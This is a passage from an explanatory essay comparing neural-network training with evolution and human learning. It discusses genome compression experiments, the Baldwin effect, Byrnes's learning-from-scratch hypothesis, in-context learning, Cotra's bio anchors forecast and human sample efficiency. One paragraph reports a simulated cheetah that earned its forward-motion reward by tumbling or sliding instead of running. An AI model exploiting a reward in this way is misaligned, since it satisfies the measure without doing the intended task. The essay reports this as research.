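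Shuvaev and colleagues were surprised to find that the head start didn't make the photograph network learn faster. It improved along the same curve as a network with random weights, but started further along it. A genome can therefore give a network useful knowledge at the start without making it quicker to learn more.

Results on new tasks were mixed. A network with a genome for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. But a genome for photographs cut the training needed to recognise house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the trained weights worked equally well, but the genome used 92 times fewer numbers. The benefit came from the early layers, which pick up general features of images. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting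 with random weights.

Compression also changed what a simulated cheetah learned. The cheetah was rewarded for moving forward. Without compression, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks generated by a genome used only conventional gaits. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, these networks started badly but adapted much faster than copies of the uncompressed networks, whose unusual movements no longer worked. A tight limit on what gets passed on can therefore favour solutions that transfer to other conditions. However, this result is only suggestive, because it concerns one simulated animal, the compression was only 4.9-fold, and the time course rests on four training runs.

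These experiments show that a short description can contain a specific skill. They don't show that this is possible at anything close to the brain's ratio, which is hundreds of times greater than the best compression here. Some of the compression may also come from redundancy that a brain lacks, since engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss in performance.

Shuvaev and colleagues optimised their genomes for performance at "birth", and a different outer loop might also have produced better learners. In *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, Tonelli and Mouret (2013) evolved networks whose connections changed with experience, on a simple task with rewards. Their results suggested that a network could learn better if its genes encoded developmental rules for building it rather than a list of its connections.

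### How learning can steer inheritance

The outer loop in the compression experiments changes the genome to match what the large network has just learned. This can't happen in biology, where a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms he developed through work. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the result resembles the Baldwin effect, a real process in which learning influences what later generations inherit even though nothing learned enters the genes.

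*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) uses a simulation to demonstrate the claim in its title. Each of 1,000 organisms has a brain with 20 possible connections, and a gene for each connection makes it present, makes it absent or leaves it undecided. Only one setting of all 20 connections is useful, so an organism with 19 right is no better off than one with none.

Without learning, evolution could barely solve this problem. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million, so a population of 1,000 making one guess each would take around 1,000 generations to find the right one. The organism that found it would then mate with an ordinary one, and their offspring would probably lose the combination.

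Hinton and Nowlan let each organism learn during its life by trying random settings for its undecided connections, up to 1,000 times, and stopping if it found the right one. Organisms that succeeded earlier had more offspring. An organism with *k* undecided connections and the rest correct needs 2ᵏ guesses on average, which is 1,024 for ten undecided connections and 512 for nine. Each additional correct gene halves the search, so organisms that are nearly right have an advantage over those that aren't. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial and "otherwise useless" set of genes.

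Over the generations, wrong genes disappeared and correct ones became common. The young inherited only genes, never the settings their parents had found, yet they started life closer and closer to the answer. Many connections stayed undecided because of how organisms were scored. The score, which determined an organism's chance of becoming a parent, rose with the number of tries it had left, from 1 for an organism that never succeeded to 20 for one that was right at birth. An organism with five undecided connections could expect to score about 19.4, so making them innate would have added little.

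The right setting in this simulation never changes. If it changed every few generations, a fixed gene would soon be wrong, and an undecided one would be more useful. Evolution should therefore build in whatever stays the same for a very long time and is slow or dangerous to learn, and leave the rest to experience. Recognizing looming predators is a good candidate for being innate, while the words of a particular language should be left to learning.

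### Which parts of the brain start out useful

Zador discusses the brain largely as a whole. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks this misses the most important distinction, which is between the parts that learn from scratch and the parts that don't. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised January 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This includes the cortex, the folded outer sheet that does most of our perceiving, speaking and planning; the striatum, which helps select actions; and the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The exceptions are mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which carry innate reactions and drives.

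Byrnes says that a part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its output helps the animal no more often than chance until that part has learned something during the animal's life. An ability to store memories, for example, is very useful, but it doesn't help the animal until some memories have been stored.

Byrnes's view differs from the old idea of a blank slate because he thinks the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between regions and the settings that make some regions learn faster than others. Innate behaviour can even depend on parts that learn from scratch. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but contains no instructions for singing one. The bird would learn to sing by trial and error, and every member of the species might end up with much the same song.

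Byrnes's evidence includes a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another brainstem circuit for running away. Their escape from birds, one of Zador's examples of innate behaviour, therefore fits Byrnes's division of the brain very well.

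He also notes that the areas of cortex that handle vision, sound, movement and language look much alike, and he thinks they run roughly the same algorithm. That makes sense if each area learns its job from the signals it receives, just as one type of network can learn to produce text, images or music. *The Neural Basis of Cognitive Development* (1997) argued similarly that the cortex has little built-in structure for particular subjects. This argument depends on the cortex being uniform, and neuroscientists disagree about how uniform it is.

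A more specific argument concerns the adult cerebellum, which has 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells. These combine incoming signals in many ways, and Byrnes thinks it is random which cell gets which nearby signal. He finds it hard to see how a genome of under a gigabyte could specify so many connections individually. Fruit flies with identical genes also differ in the wiring of cells that seem to do the same job. If the signals are mixed differently in each animal, the genome can't set in advance how the cells that receive the mixtures should respond, so those cells have to learn.

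*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions had evolved detailed built-in instructions and the cortex had evolved more generic ones. But the number of cell types is an indirect measure of how much a region can do before it learns.

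Many scientists would reject Byrnes's view of the cortex. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think the cortex contains specialised mechanisms that evolved for particular problems. The Transmitter reports that, in brain scans, activity in infants' visual cortex appears to distinguish 12 categories of image, including birds and trees, by two months. This might support the psychologists' view, but the infants could also have learned the categories. Byrnes calculates that a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, so even a two-month-old has had plenty of time to learn.

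Animals that have never seen anything can still have cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and blocking them seriously disrupts the visual cortex. The cortex may therefore be learning from signals that the animal's own body generates, in which case whether to call the result innate or learned is partly a matter of definition.

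Byrnes's hypothesis is plausible but unproven. He says most of his confidence comes from how well it has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is a weaker reason for anyone who hasn't done that work. To refute it, researchers would need to find a useful behaviour that the cortex controls and the animal never had to learn. This is hard because they would have to rule out learning in the womb and establish which part of the brain controls the behaviour.

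Despite Byrnes's criticism of Zador, both think that the genome contains rules rather than a wiring list, and that animals have many innate behaviours. The deer mice fit either view, since they could inherit a digging routine or a liking for a certain kind of tunnel, which would then reward the right digging. Zador and Byrnes disagree about whether the brain regions that do most of an adult's thinking contain anything useful before they learn. If Byrnes is right, people inherit a very good system for learning language and reasoning, but not the skills themselves.

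### A model's starting point and how to change it

Before pretraining, a language model looks a lot like the cortex as Byrnes describes it, with a designed architecture and random weights. The design can be brief. The code and settings for the largest K2-Horizon model, without its weights, should fit in a very small file. Its 375 billion trained weights take up about 750 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits each, which is a thousand times the capacity of the human genome, and nearly all of that comes from training.

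An untrained model has nothing that corresponds to the hypothalamus or brainstem. A newborn can breathe, suck and cry while its cortex is still learning, whereas an untrained language model can only produce gibberish. Engineers can accept this, as Zador's argument about survival explains, because a network that is useless for its first thousand training steps only uses up some computing time, while an animal that is useless for its first month will probably die.

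A model's architecture can provide a strong prior even when its weights are random. A convolutional network, a common design for images, can't recognise anything before training, but it uses the same small filters at every position in a picture, so what it learns about an edge in one corner also applies in the others.

Researchers can also put a prior into a network's starting weights, as McCoy and Griffiths did in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They began with a Bayesian model, a program whose prior is written out explicitly. The model learns artificial languages from a few examples. Such a language might consist of all strings with some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. The prior favours languages with simple descriptions. McCoy and Griffiths drew many languages from this prior and had a network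 learn them one at a time, from a handful of strings each. After each attempt, an outer loop adjusted the network's starting weights so that the next attempt would go better.

The outer loop in this experiment selects for learning well, whereas the one in the compression experiments selected for already doing the task well. The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from few examples, much as the Bayesian model does, but a network with the same architecture and random starting weights could not. The trained network could also learn from real English spoken to children, which is too large and messy for the Bayesian model to handle, and it did slightly better on this than the network with random starting weights. So two networks with the same architecture and the same data can generalise differently because of their starting weights alone. The small gain on English suggests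 that a preference for simple artificial languages is only a small part of what helps a network learn a real one.

Lee and colleagues (2026) installed a prior more indirectly in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells repeatedly update their states according to their neighbours' states. Lee and colleagues used small random neural networks as the update rules, turned the changing grids into token sequences, and trained a language model to predict those sequences before it saw any text. Because different sequences follow different rules, the model has to infer the rule from the earlier part of each sequence.

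After 164 million tokens of automata data, ordinary training on text went up to 1.6 times faster, and the model ended up as much as 6% better at predicting text. Starting with the automata even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. The automata contain no words or facts, so the model can't have gained any knowledge of language from them. Lee and colleagues traced most of the benefit to the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens affect the next prediction. The model probably kept a general readiness to find the rule behind a sequence, which is closer to the innate learning machinery that Byrnes describes than to a deer mouse's inherited way of digging.

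## Which human process pretraining resembles

Training on cellular automata makes a network learn faster from text, although the automata contain no text. A slow process changed how well a faster one works, as evolution did for the learning people do during their lives, so it is natural to compare pretraining to evolution. But pretraining also resembles an education, since the network starts out ignorant and learns facts, grammar and code. The people who build and study language models disagree about which comparison is better, and making at least one influential forecast required choosing between them.

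### Learning in two loops

The slow process is the outer loop, and the faster learning that it shapes is the inner loop. Engineers can build both, and Grimmer sets out how. The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent on one task. A network starts with weights *w*₀ and takes *k* steps, which bring it to *w*ₖ. The outer loop then asks how good the starting weights were, judging them by the loss *L* after learning:

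*M*(*w*₀) = average over tasks of *L*(*w*ₖ)

*w*₀(new) = *w*₀(old) − *β* × ∂*M*/∂*w*₀

Here *β* is the outer loop's learning rate. The cycle then repeats with fresh tasks, beginning from the new starting weights. Finn and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 as MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning. A later version, MAML++, adds up the loss from every learning step instead of using only the last one. Grimmer compares MAML to a final exam and MAML++ to regular assignments.

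The difference is visible even in a learner with a single weight. Suppose its loss on task A is *w*², so the ideal weight is 0, and its loss on task B is 0.1 × (*w* − 10)², so the ideal weight is 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step on task A takes the weight to exactly 0 from any starting value, but one step on task B moves it only a tenth of the way to 10.

- If the learner can't learn at all, the best fixed weight for the two tasks together is about 0.9.
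- If only the loss after one step counts, the best start is 10, because the learner will master task A anyway.
- If the loss before the step counts as well, the best start is about 1.5.

Grimmer argues that young animals are in the last of these situations, because their early mistakes can kill them, as in the survival formula of Shuvaev and colleagues. He imagines birds whose predators differ from one generation to the next, where each failure to identify a predator carries the same risk of death. The logarithm of a bird's chance of surviving childhood then falls in proportion to its number of failures. Selection therefore acts on every failure during childhood, which gives the same objective as MAML++.

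He also derives a rule for how the average genes *g* of a lineage change:

*g*(next generation) = *g*(now) + *σ*² × ∂(log fitness)/∂*g* + noise

The amount of genetic variation, *σ*², corresponds to the learning rate. The derivation assumes asexual reproduction, genes that vary continuously and a small spread of variants, so it applies to humans only loosely. It links evolution to gradient descent mathematically, but it doesn't help decide which human process pretraining resembles, because Grimmer also uses gradient steps for the inner loop and the same formula would fit a lifetime equally well.

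### How predicting text can produce a learner

Nobody programs a language model to learn from its context. The ability can arise because the pretraining loss turns every document into a small learning problem. For a document with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, the loss is:

−log *p*(*x*₁) − log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) − log *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) − …

In pretraining, gradient descent on the weights is the outer loop, and reading one document is the inner loop. The weights stay fixed while the network reads a document, but it has more text to draw on with each token. A network that picks up the document's pattern early gets a lower total loss, much as in MAML++.

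The trick coins from earlier show what this inner loop has to do. Suppose the training text contains many strings of coin tosses, half from fair coins and half from two-headed ones. A network gets the lowest average loss by predicting heads with a probability of 75% on the first toss and 94% after three heads in a row. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of coin equally likely and applied Bayes' rule would make the same predictions. If only 1% of the strings came from two-headed coins, the best prediction after three heads would be 54%. In-context learning therefore starts from a prior set by the mix of pretraining documents and updates it using the data in the context.

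Real networks do something like this when they fit straight lines. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described the experiments to Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Researchers trained a network on pairs of numbers, *x* and *y*, that lay on a line, and it learned to give the right *y* for a new *x*. A conventional program could find the line by gradient descent, measuring its error and adjusting its guess a few times. The researchers found traces of a similar procedure in the network's weights. They also wrote weights by hand that made a network carry out gradient descent as it read. Karpathy was speaking from memory, and he said only that large language models might work the same way.

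Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he had seen the behaviour in an early language model (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He said the model could take a list of house prices and floor areas and continue the pattern. It did the regression rather badly, but the numbers were new to it.

Pretraining can also lower the loss by storing facts, which does nothing for the inner loop. Steven Byrnes sees a conflict between storing facts and learning from the input in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay from the time of GPT-3. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad human-level abilities.) A model can pass a quiz on a biology textbook by learning from the book as it reads or by already knowing the contents. Knowing more at the start makes any task easier, so training rewards stored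 knowledge and weakens the pressure to learn from the input. The automata data avoided this problem because each sequence followed a different rule. Byrnes thinks human evolution avoided it because the genome is too small to hold the textbook.

### The case for evolution

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues most directly that pretraining corresponds to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. He starts with four ways training differs from human learning. Training and use are separate phases. A model trains on several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. Teaching it a new skill by gradient descent takes a large dataset, whereas a person may need only an explanation or a few examples. Training on one skill can also wreck another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

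All four differences shrink if pretraining is compared to evolution. Evolution is separate from the lives it leads to, it has drawn on an enormous amount of ancestral experience, it is slow, and it can lose old abilities. A reader of Buckman's post gave the example of our lineage losing the ability to breathe underwater. Like human learning, in-context learning needs only a few examples and works in real time.

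This is a good argument against treating pretraining as a childhood, but it doesn't show that evolution is a good match. Buckman himself points out two problems with the evolution analogy. Large models have more parameters than human DNA could store, and a model at the start of a conversation, which the analogy treats as its birth, is far more advanced than a baby.

Karpathy also argues from his work at OpenAI on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. They began with almost no abilities and pressed keys more or less at random, so they earned too few rewards to learn anything. Such agents now work much better because developers build them on pretrained language models. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model the abilities it needs before it can learn from rewards. Biological evolution gives a zebra its initial abilities, such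 as running after its mother minutes after birth.

He doesn't take the comparison much further than that. He says that developers are building "ghosts", a different kind of intelligence from animals, because pretraining imitates documents that people put on the internet. His argument identifies one similarity between pretraining and evolution: both make later learning by reward feasible, though they could do so by very different means.

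### The case for a lifetime

Byrnes prefers a different analogy, in which the human genome corresponds to the code that sets up and trains a network, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to the trained model. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers' work rather than to any part of training. Engineers design an AI's learning algorithm and write its reward function themselves, whereas evolution produced both the brain's learning algorithm and the system that calculates its rewards.

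His target is a specific version of the evolution analogy with three parts:

1. People run an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so that people don't understand how the result operates.
3. The inner algorithm is the finished AGI and works without the outer one.

Byrnes gives several reasons to doubt that anyone will build AGI this way. Engineers who copy nature don't usually rerun evolution. The Wright brothers, for example, borrowed ideas from soaring birds but didn't evolve their aircraft over many generations. He also thinks that automated search suits programs that need little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms are simple in principle but need a great deal of compute to run. If each trial of a learning algorithm takes months,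 an outer loop gets too few results to design one from scratch and can do little more than tune a few settings.

These are good reasons to expect engineers to keep designing the outer algorithm, as they have so far, but weaker reasons to doubt that a learner can emerge inside it. In pretraining, each trial of an inner loop is a single document, which takes very little time to process, and gradient descent gets a detailed correction from every document.

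Byrnes's own scheme fits poorly with what happens after training. Suppose someone believes that demand usually falls as prices rise, then reads that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. They would reconcile the two and remember the result, whether they were in a classroom or at work. A model's weights would change if it met this conflict in training, but in use it would have to resolve the conflict in context, by a different process, and would keep nothing afterwards.

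Byrnes therefore puts GPT-3 in a different category from people, one for systems that start with a lot of knowledge and can add to it on their own to some degree. He knows of no animal like that, because he thinks animals are born with instincts but no connected knowledge of the world. He considered such a system unlikely to reach AGI, partly because its context was limited. By 2026, Amodei was describing models with a million-token context as very good at learning and adapting within it. Amodei is a developer judging his own field's products, but his description suggests that this approach has progressed further than Byrnes expected.

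### Between the two, or neither

Amodei agrees that the comparison with human learning doesn't fully fit, since models need far more data than people but also start with much less built in. He proposes a scale that runs from evolution to long-term learning, short-term learning and then immediate reaction. He places pretraining and training by reward somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

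Patel asked why companies spend so much effort training models to use particular office programs if pretraining can be wasteful because it is like evolution, and the resulting model learns efficiently in context. Amodei answered that the aim is a general ability, and that developers want a wide range of tasks for the same reason they wanted a wide range of text. His answer is coherent, but it implies that in-context learning doesn't yet do everything that learning does for a person.

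Ilya Sutskever told Patel that pretraining has no human analogue, but when Patel suggested the first 15 or so years of life and three billion years of evolution, he saw some likeness to each and said that pretraining "tries to play the role of both." But a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of the data, knows much less than a model and knows it more deeply. Evolution may also supply things that are hard to get from text. Sutskever mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

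He also argued that evolution could have given us a detailed prior for vision or movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those reliably too, he suspects that they inherit a better way of learning in general. An old ability that happens to suit mathematics could also explain this, so his argument doesn't prove that a better learning method exists, but it is a reason to look for one.

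### The same tests for every match

It helps to ask the same things of each process.

| | Human evolution | A human lifetime | Pretraining | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | Mainly connections in the brain | The weights | Temporary values computed from the context |
| What the next round starts with | A genome of at most 0.75 gigabytes, from which a brain must grow | The same brain, as yesterday left it | All the weights, as the last step left them | Nothing, once the context is cleared |
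| What the process improves | Success in passing on genes | Prediction, reward and other things | Prediction of the next token | Nothing of its own, though prediction usually improves |
| What it leaves behind | Instincts and a way of learning | Knowledge, skills and habits | Knowledge and a way of learning | Only what someone saves |

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a round. If a round is one step of gradient descent, pretraining looks like a lifetime, because each step builds on the last, whereas in evolution every generation grows a new brain from an egg. If a round is one conversation, Buckman's comparison to evolution looks better, since each conversation starts from the same weights and leaves them unchanged. Even then, the largest K2-Horizon model starts each conversation with about a thousand times as much information as a genome could hold.

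The pretraining objective doesn't closely match either evolution or upbringing. Predicting text is not closely related to having descendants. It is closer to the way people learn by predicting what they will see and hear next, but a child also acts and learns what its actions lead to.

Patel objected to Karpathy that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself (the last row of the table). Karpathy accepted the point but replied that pretraining also separately builds the internal circuits that make in-context learning and problem-solving possible. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the rest, which he calls a "cognitive core", because he suspects that models rely too heavily on what they remember and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet.

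Karpathy's division fits the evidence better than matching pretraining to any single human process. Pretraining does two jobs that are largely separate in people, who inherit a way of learning and then use it to acquire most of their knowledge. Amodei is right that pretraining resembles both processes, but placing it halfway between them on a scale is misleading. For example, it passes on far more knowledge than either a genome or a childhood does. So a comparison with evolution may help explain why a model can learn from three examples, but it will be little use for working out what the model has learned about history.

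### What 0.07 bits and 320 kilobytes measure

Weights and context also differ greatly in how much room they have for each token. Patel raised this with Karpathy because he wondered why models seem most intelligent when they work something out in context. He used Llama 3, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training. If each weight takes 16 bits, the calculation is:

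(70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) ÷ (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.07 bits per token

For the context he gave 320 kilobytes per token. This is the size of the KV cache, the values that a transformer stores about each token so that later tokens can make use of it. Llama 3's published design confirms the figure. The model has 80 layers, each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, and each number takes two bytes:

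80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

The ratio is about 35 million to one, as Patel said, but he went too far in describing it as a difference in how much information the model takes in per token. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify the next token. The 2.6 million bits that the cache stores for each token therefore can't all be new information. A computer could delete the whole cache and rebuild it from the text and the weights, so the cache is a large working copy of information they already contain.

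The smaller number has problems too. It's an average, and a fact that appears in thousands of documents will get far more room than one that appears once. It also depends on how long training lasts. If Meta had stopped halfway, the figure would have doubled to 0.15 bits, and the model would have been worse. A low figure also isn't evidence that pretraining resembles evolution, because any fixed amount of storage gives a low figure when divided by a long enough history. Dividing the genome's six billion bits by the 730 billion words that Grimmer's line of ancestors heard gives 0.008 bits per word, but hardly any of the genome has to do with language.

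The comparison does show that the weights can't hold a full copy of the training text, while every token in the context remains available to the model. Karpathy sensibly concludes from this that knowledge in the weights is like a hazy memory of something one read a year ago, and that the context is like working memory. Models do answer questions about a book better when the relevant chapter is in the context, as we would expect if he is right. But both kinds of memory belong to a single human lifetime, and Karpathy has also called pretraining a kind of evolution. He used the two analogies to explain different properties of the model.

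### A forecast that needed an answer

The choice of which human process to compare with pretraining had large consequences in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, tried to estimate when AI would transform the world. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Human intelligence was the only example available, so she used the computation that had gone into producing it, which could mean the computation in one childhood or in the whole of evolution.

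For a lifetime, she took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a brain and 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

For evolution, she counted all the nervous systems since the first neurons. Most of them were tiny, so she treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm that performs 10⁴ FLOP per second, with 10²¹ of them alive at any time, for about 10¹⁶ seconds:

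10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The evolution figure is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure. Cotra distrusted the lifetime figure because GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and because babies may be born with useful priors that a network has to acquire. She raised the estimate a thousandfold for reasons like these, then about tenfold more because companies would already have built a transformative model if so little computation were enough. She thought the evolution figure was probably too high. By her count, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used less computation in its entire training than evolution used in a second.

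She also included estimates between these extremes. Three assumed a neural network with about ten times the computing power of a brain. They differed in the "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. Another assumed a model with as few parameters as the genome has bytes. Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*, lists the weight she gave each.

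| Basis of the estimate | Median computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

Combined with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms, this gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2052.

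That date now looks much too late. The blogger Scott Alexander explained why in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a 2025 report card by John Crox on an updated version of the model. The forecast was fairly accurate about spending and chip prices. Its main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, adjusted its rate of progress downwards, and written that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Overall, the forecast expected computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. With the newer figures, the updated model gives 2030 for human-level AI.

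Growth rates matter so much here because the anchors are so far apart. Even after Cotra's adjustments, her lifetime and evolution estimates differ by a factor of 10¹³. Closing that gap would take 23 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and less than 13 at 10.7-fold. A forecast based on only one of the two would have been very different. But Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out in Cotra's average. Keeping only the neural network anchor with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed her result.

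*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the cancelling is not reassuring. It compares the forecast to one from an economist whose average is sensible but includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens. If a method produces extremes like these, there is little reason to trust the middle. The reply's main example is nematodes, which account for over 90% of the evolution estimate, although what an individual worm computes has no bearing on how humans evolved.

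The objection is to the relevance of the count, so checking the arithmetic can't answer it. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used a completely different method, estimating the computation from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. Their upper bound was 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, within a factor of five of Cotra's figure. This agreement makes the size of the number more credible, but neither method gives a reason why training a model should take as much computation as all those animals performed. The unadjusted lifetime count has already failed as a guide. According to Epoch AI, by 2022 Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice Cotra's figure for a human life, and PaLM did not bring about a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

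## Why people need less data than models

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people seem to have much more of it than language models. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel estimated the gap in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumed that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. For someone who is awake 16 hours a day, that comes to about 200 million words by adulthood:

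2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A hundred trillion is 500,000 times the human figure of 200 million, and Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold.

This ratio compares amounts of data without accounting for differences in what is learned. A frontier model learns far more chemistry, case law and Portuguese than any 18-year-old, so part of the extra text went into things the 18-year-old never learned. That explanation applies less to Patel's other examples, which compare roughly the same skill. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work.

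Several explanations could be true at once, and their effects would multiply, so it helps to ask how large a factor each could account for.

### What players bring to a new game

A teenager learning to drive has already spent 16 years watching objects move. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such earlier knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, fetches a key and takes it to a door. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then changed how the game looked but kept its layout and rules, and a different group of 120 people played each version.

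| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
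| All of these kinds of cue masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the cues masked, players explored almost at random, and many said they could solve the game only by memorising it. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

The altered versions might have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues tested a program on a smaller game. The program started with no knowledge and learned from rewards, including a bonus for curiosity. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what could be climbed made no significant difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues think this is because the program used a convolutional network, whose design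 builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

These results also give a rough estimate of how much of the gap the visual cues explain. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, or about 1,300 times as many. In the larger game, masking the cues slowed people down 11-fold. If the two figures can be combined, the cues leave a factor of more than 100 unexplained. But the games differed in size, and players in the hardest version still knew that things fall, what the arrow keys do and that games have goals. Some of this knowledge also helped players in the original game, where turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised their time to nearly three minutes.

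The experiment can't separate inherited knowledge from learned knowledge. People learn what keys are for, but infants have a basic notion of objects at two months. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months and can rapidly recognize individual objects at around 18 to 24 months. Players did worst when they lost the cues that infants master first. Patel objects that the genome is too small for evolution to have pretrained us the way developers pretrain a model, but the size of the genome doesn't limit what people learn during their lives.

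Earlier learning probably isn't enough to explain the driving example, though. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's experience. Steven Byrnes argues that if experience were all that was missing, a developer could let a general learning program watch videos and explore virtual worlds for the equivalent of 18 years, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would be much easier than what the car companies have done, and he thinks no existing program can do it.

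Strong expectations can also make people learn less. Dubey and colleagues built another game, with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. All 30 people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What a child sees

Words are only a tiny part of what reaches a child's brain. In a 2024 talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated how much data a child receives through the eyes by the age of four:

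2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He compared this with 10 trillion tokens of text at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By his estimate, the child receives nearly 60 times as much data.

A 2026 correction changes three of the inputs. Koch and colleagues had measured the signals from guinea-pig retinas in 2006, and their results imply about 10 *bits* per second for each human fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see much the same scene, so the correction counts them as 1.2 eyes. By 2026, developers were also training open models on as many as 40 trillion tokens. For a 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds, the new totals are:

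Vision: 1.2 million fibres × 10 bits × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Text: 4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

The child now receives 15 times as much as the model. Hearing, touch and the other senses might double that.

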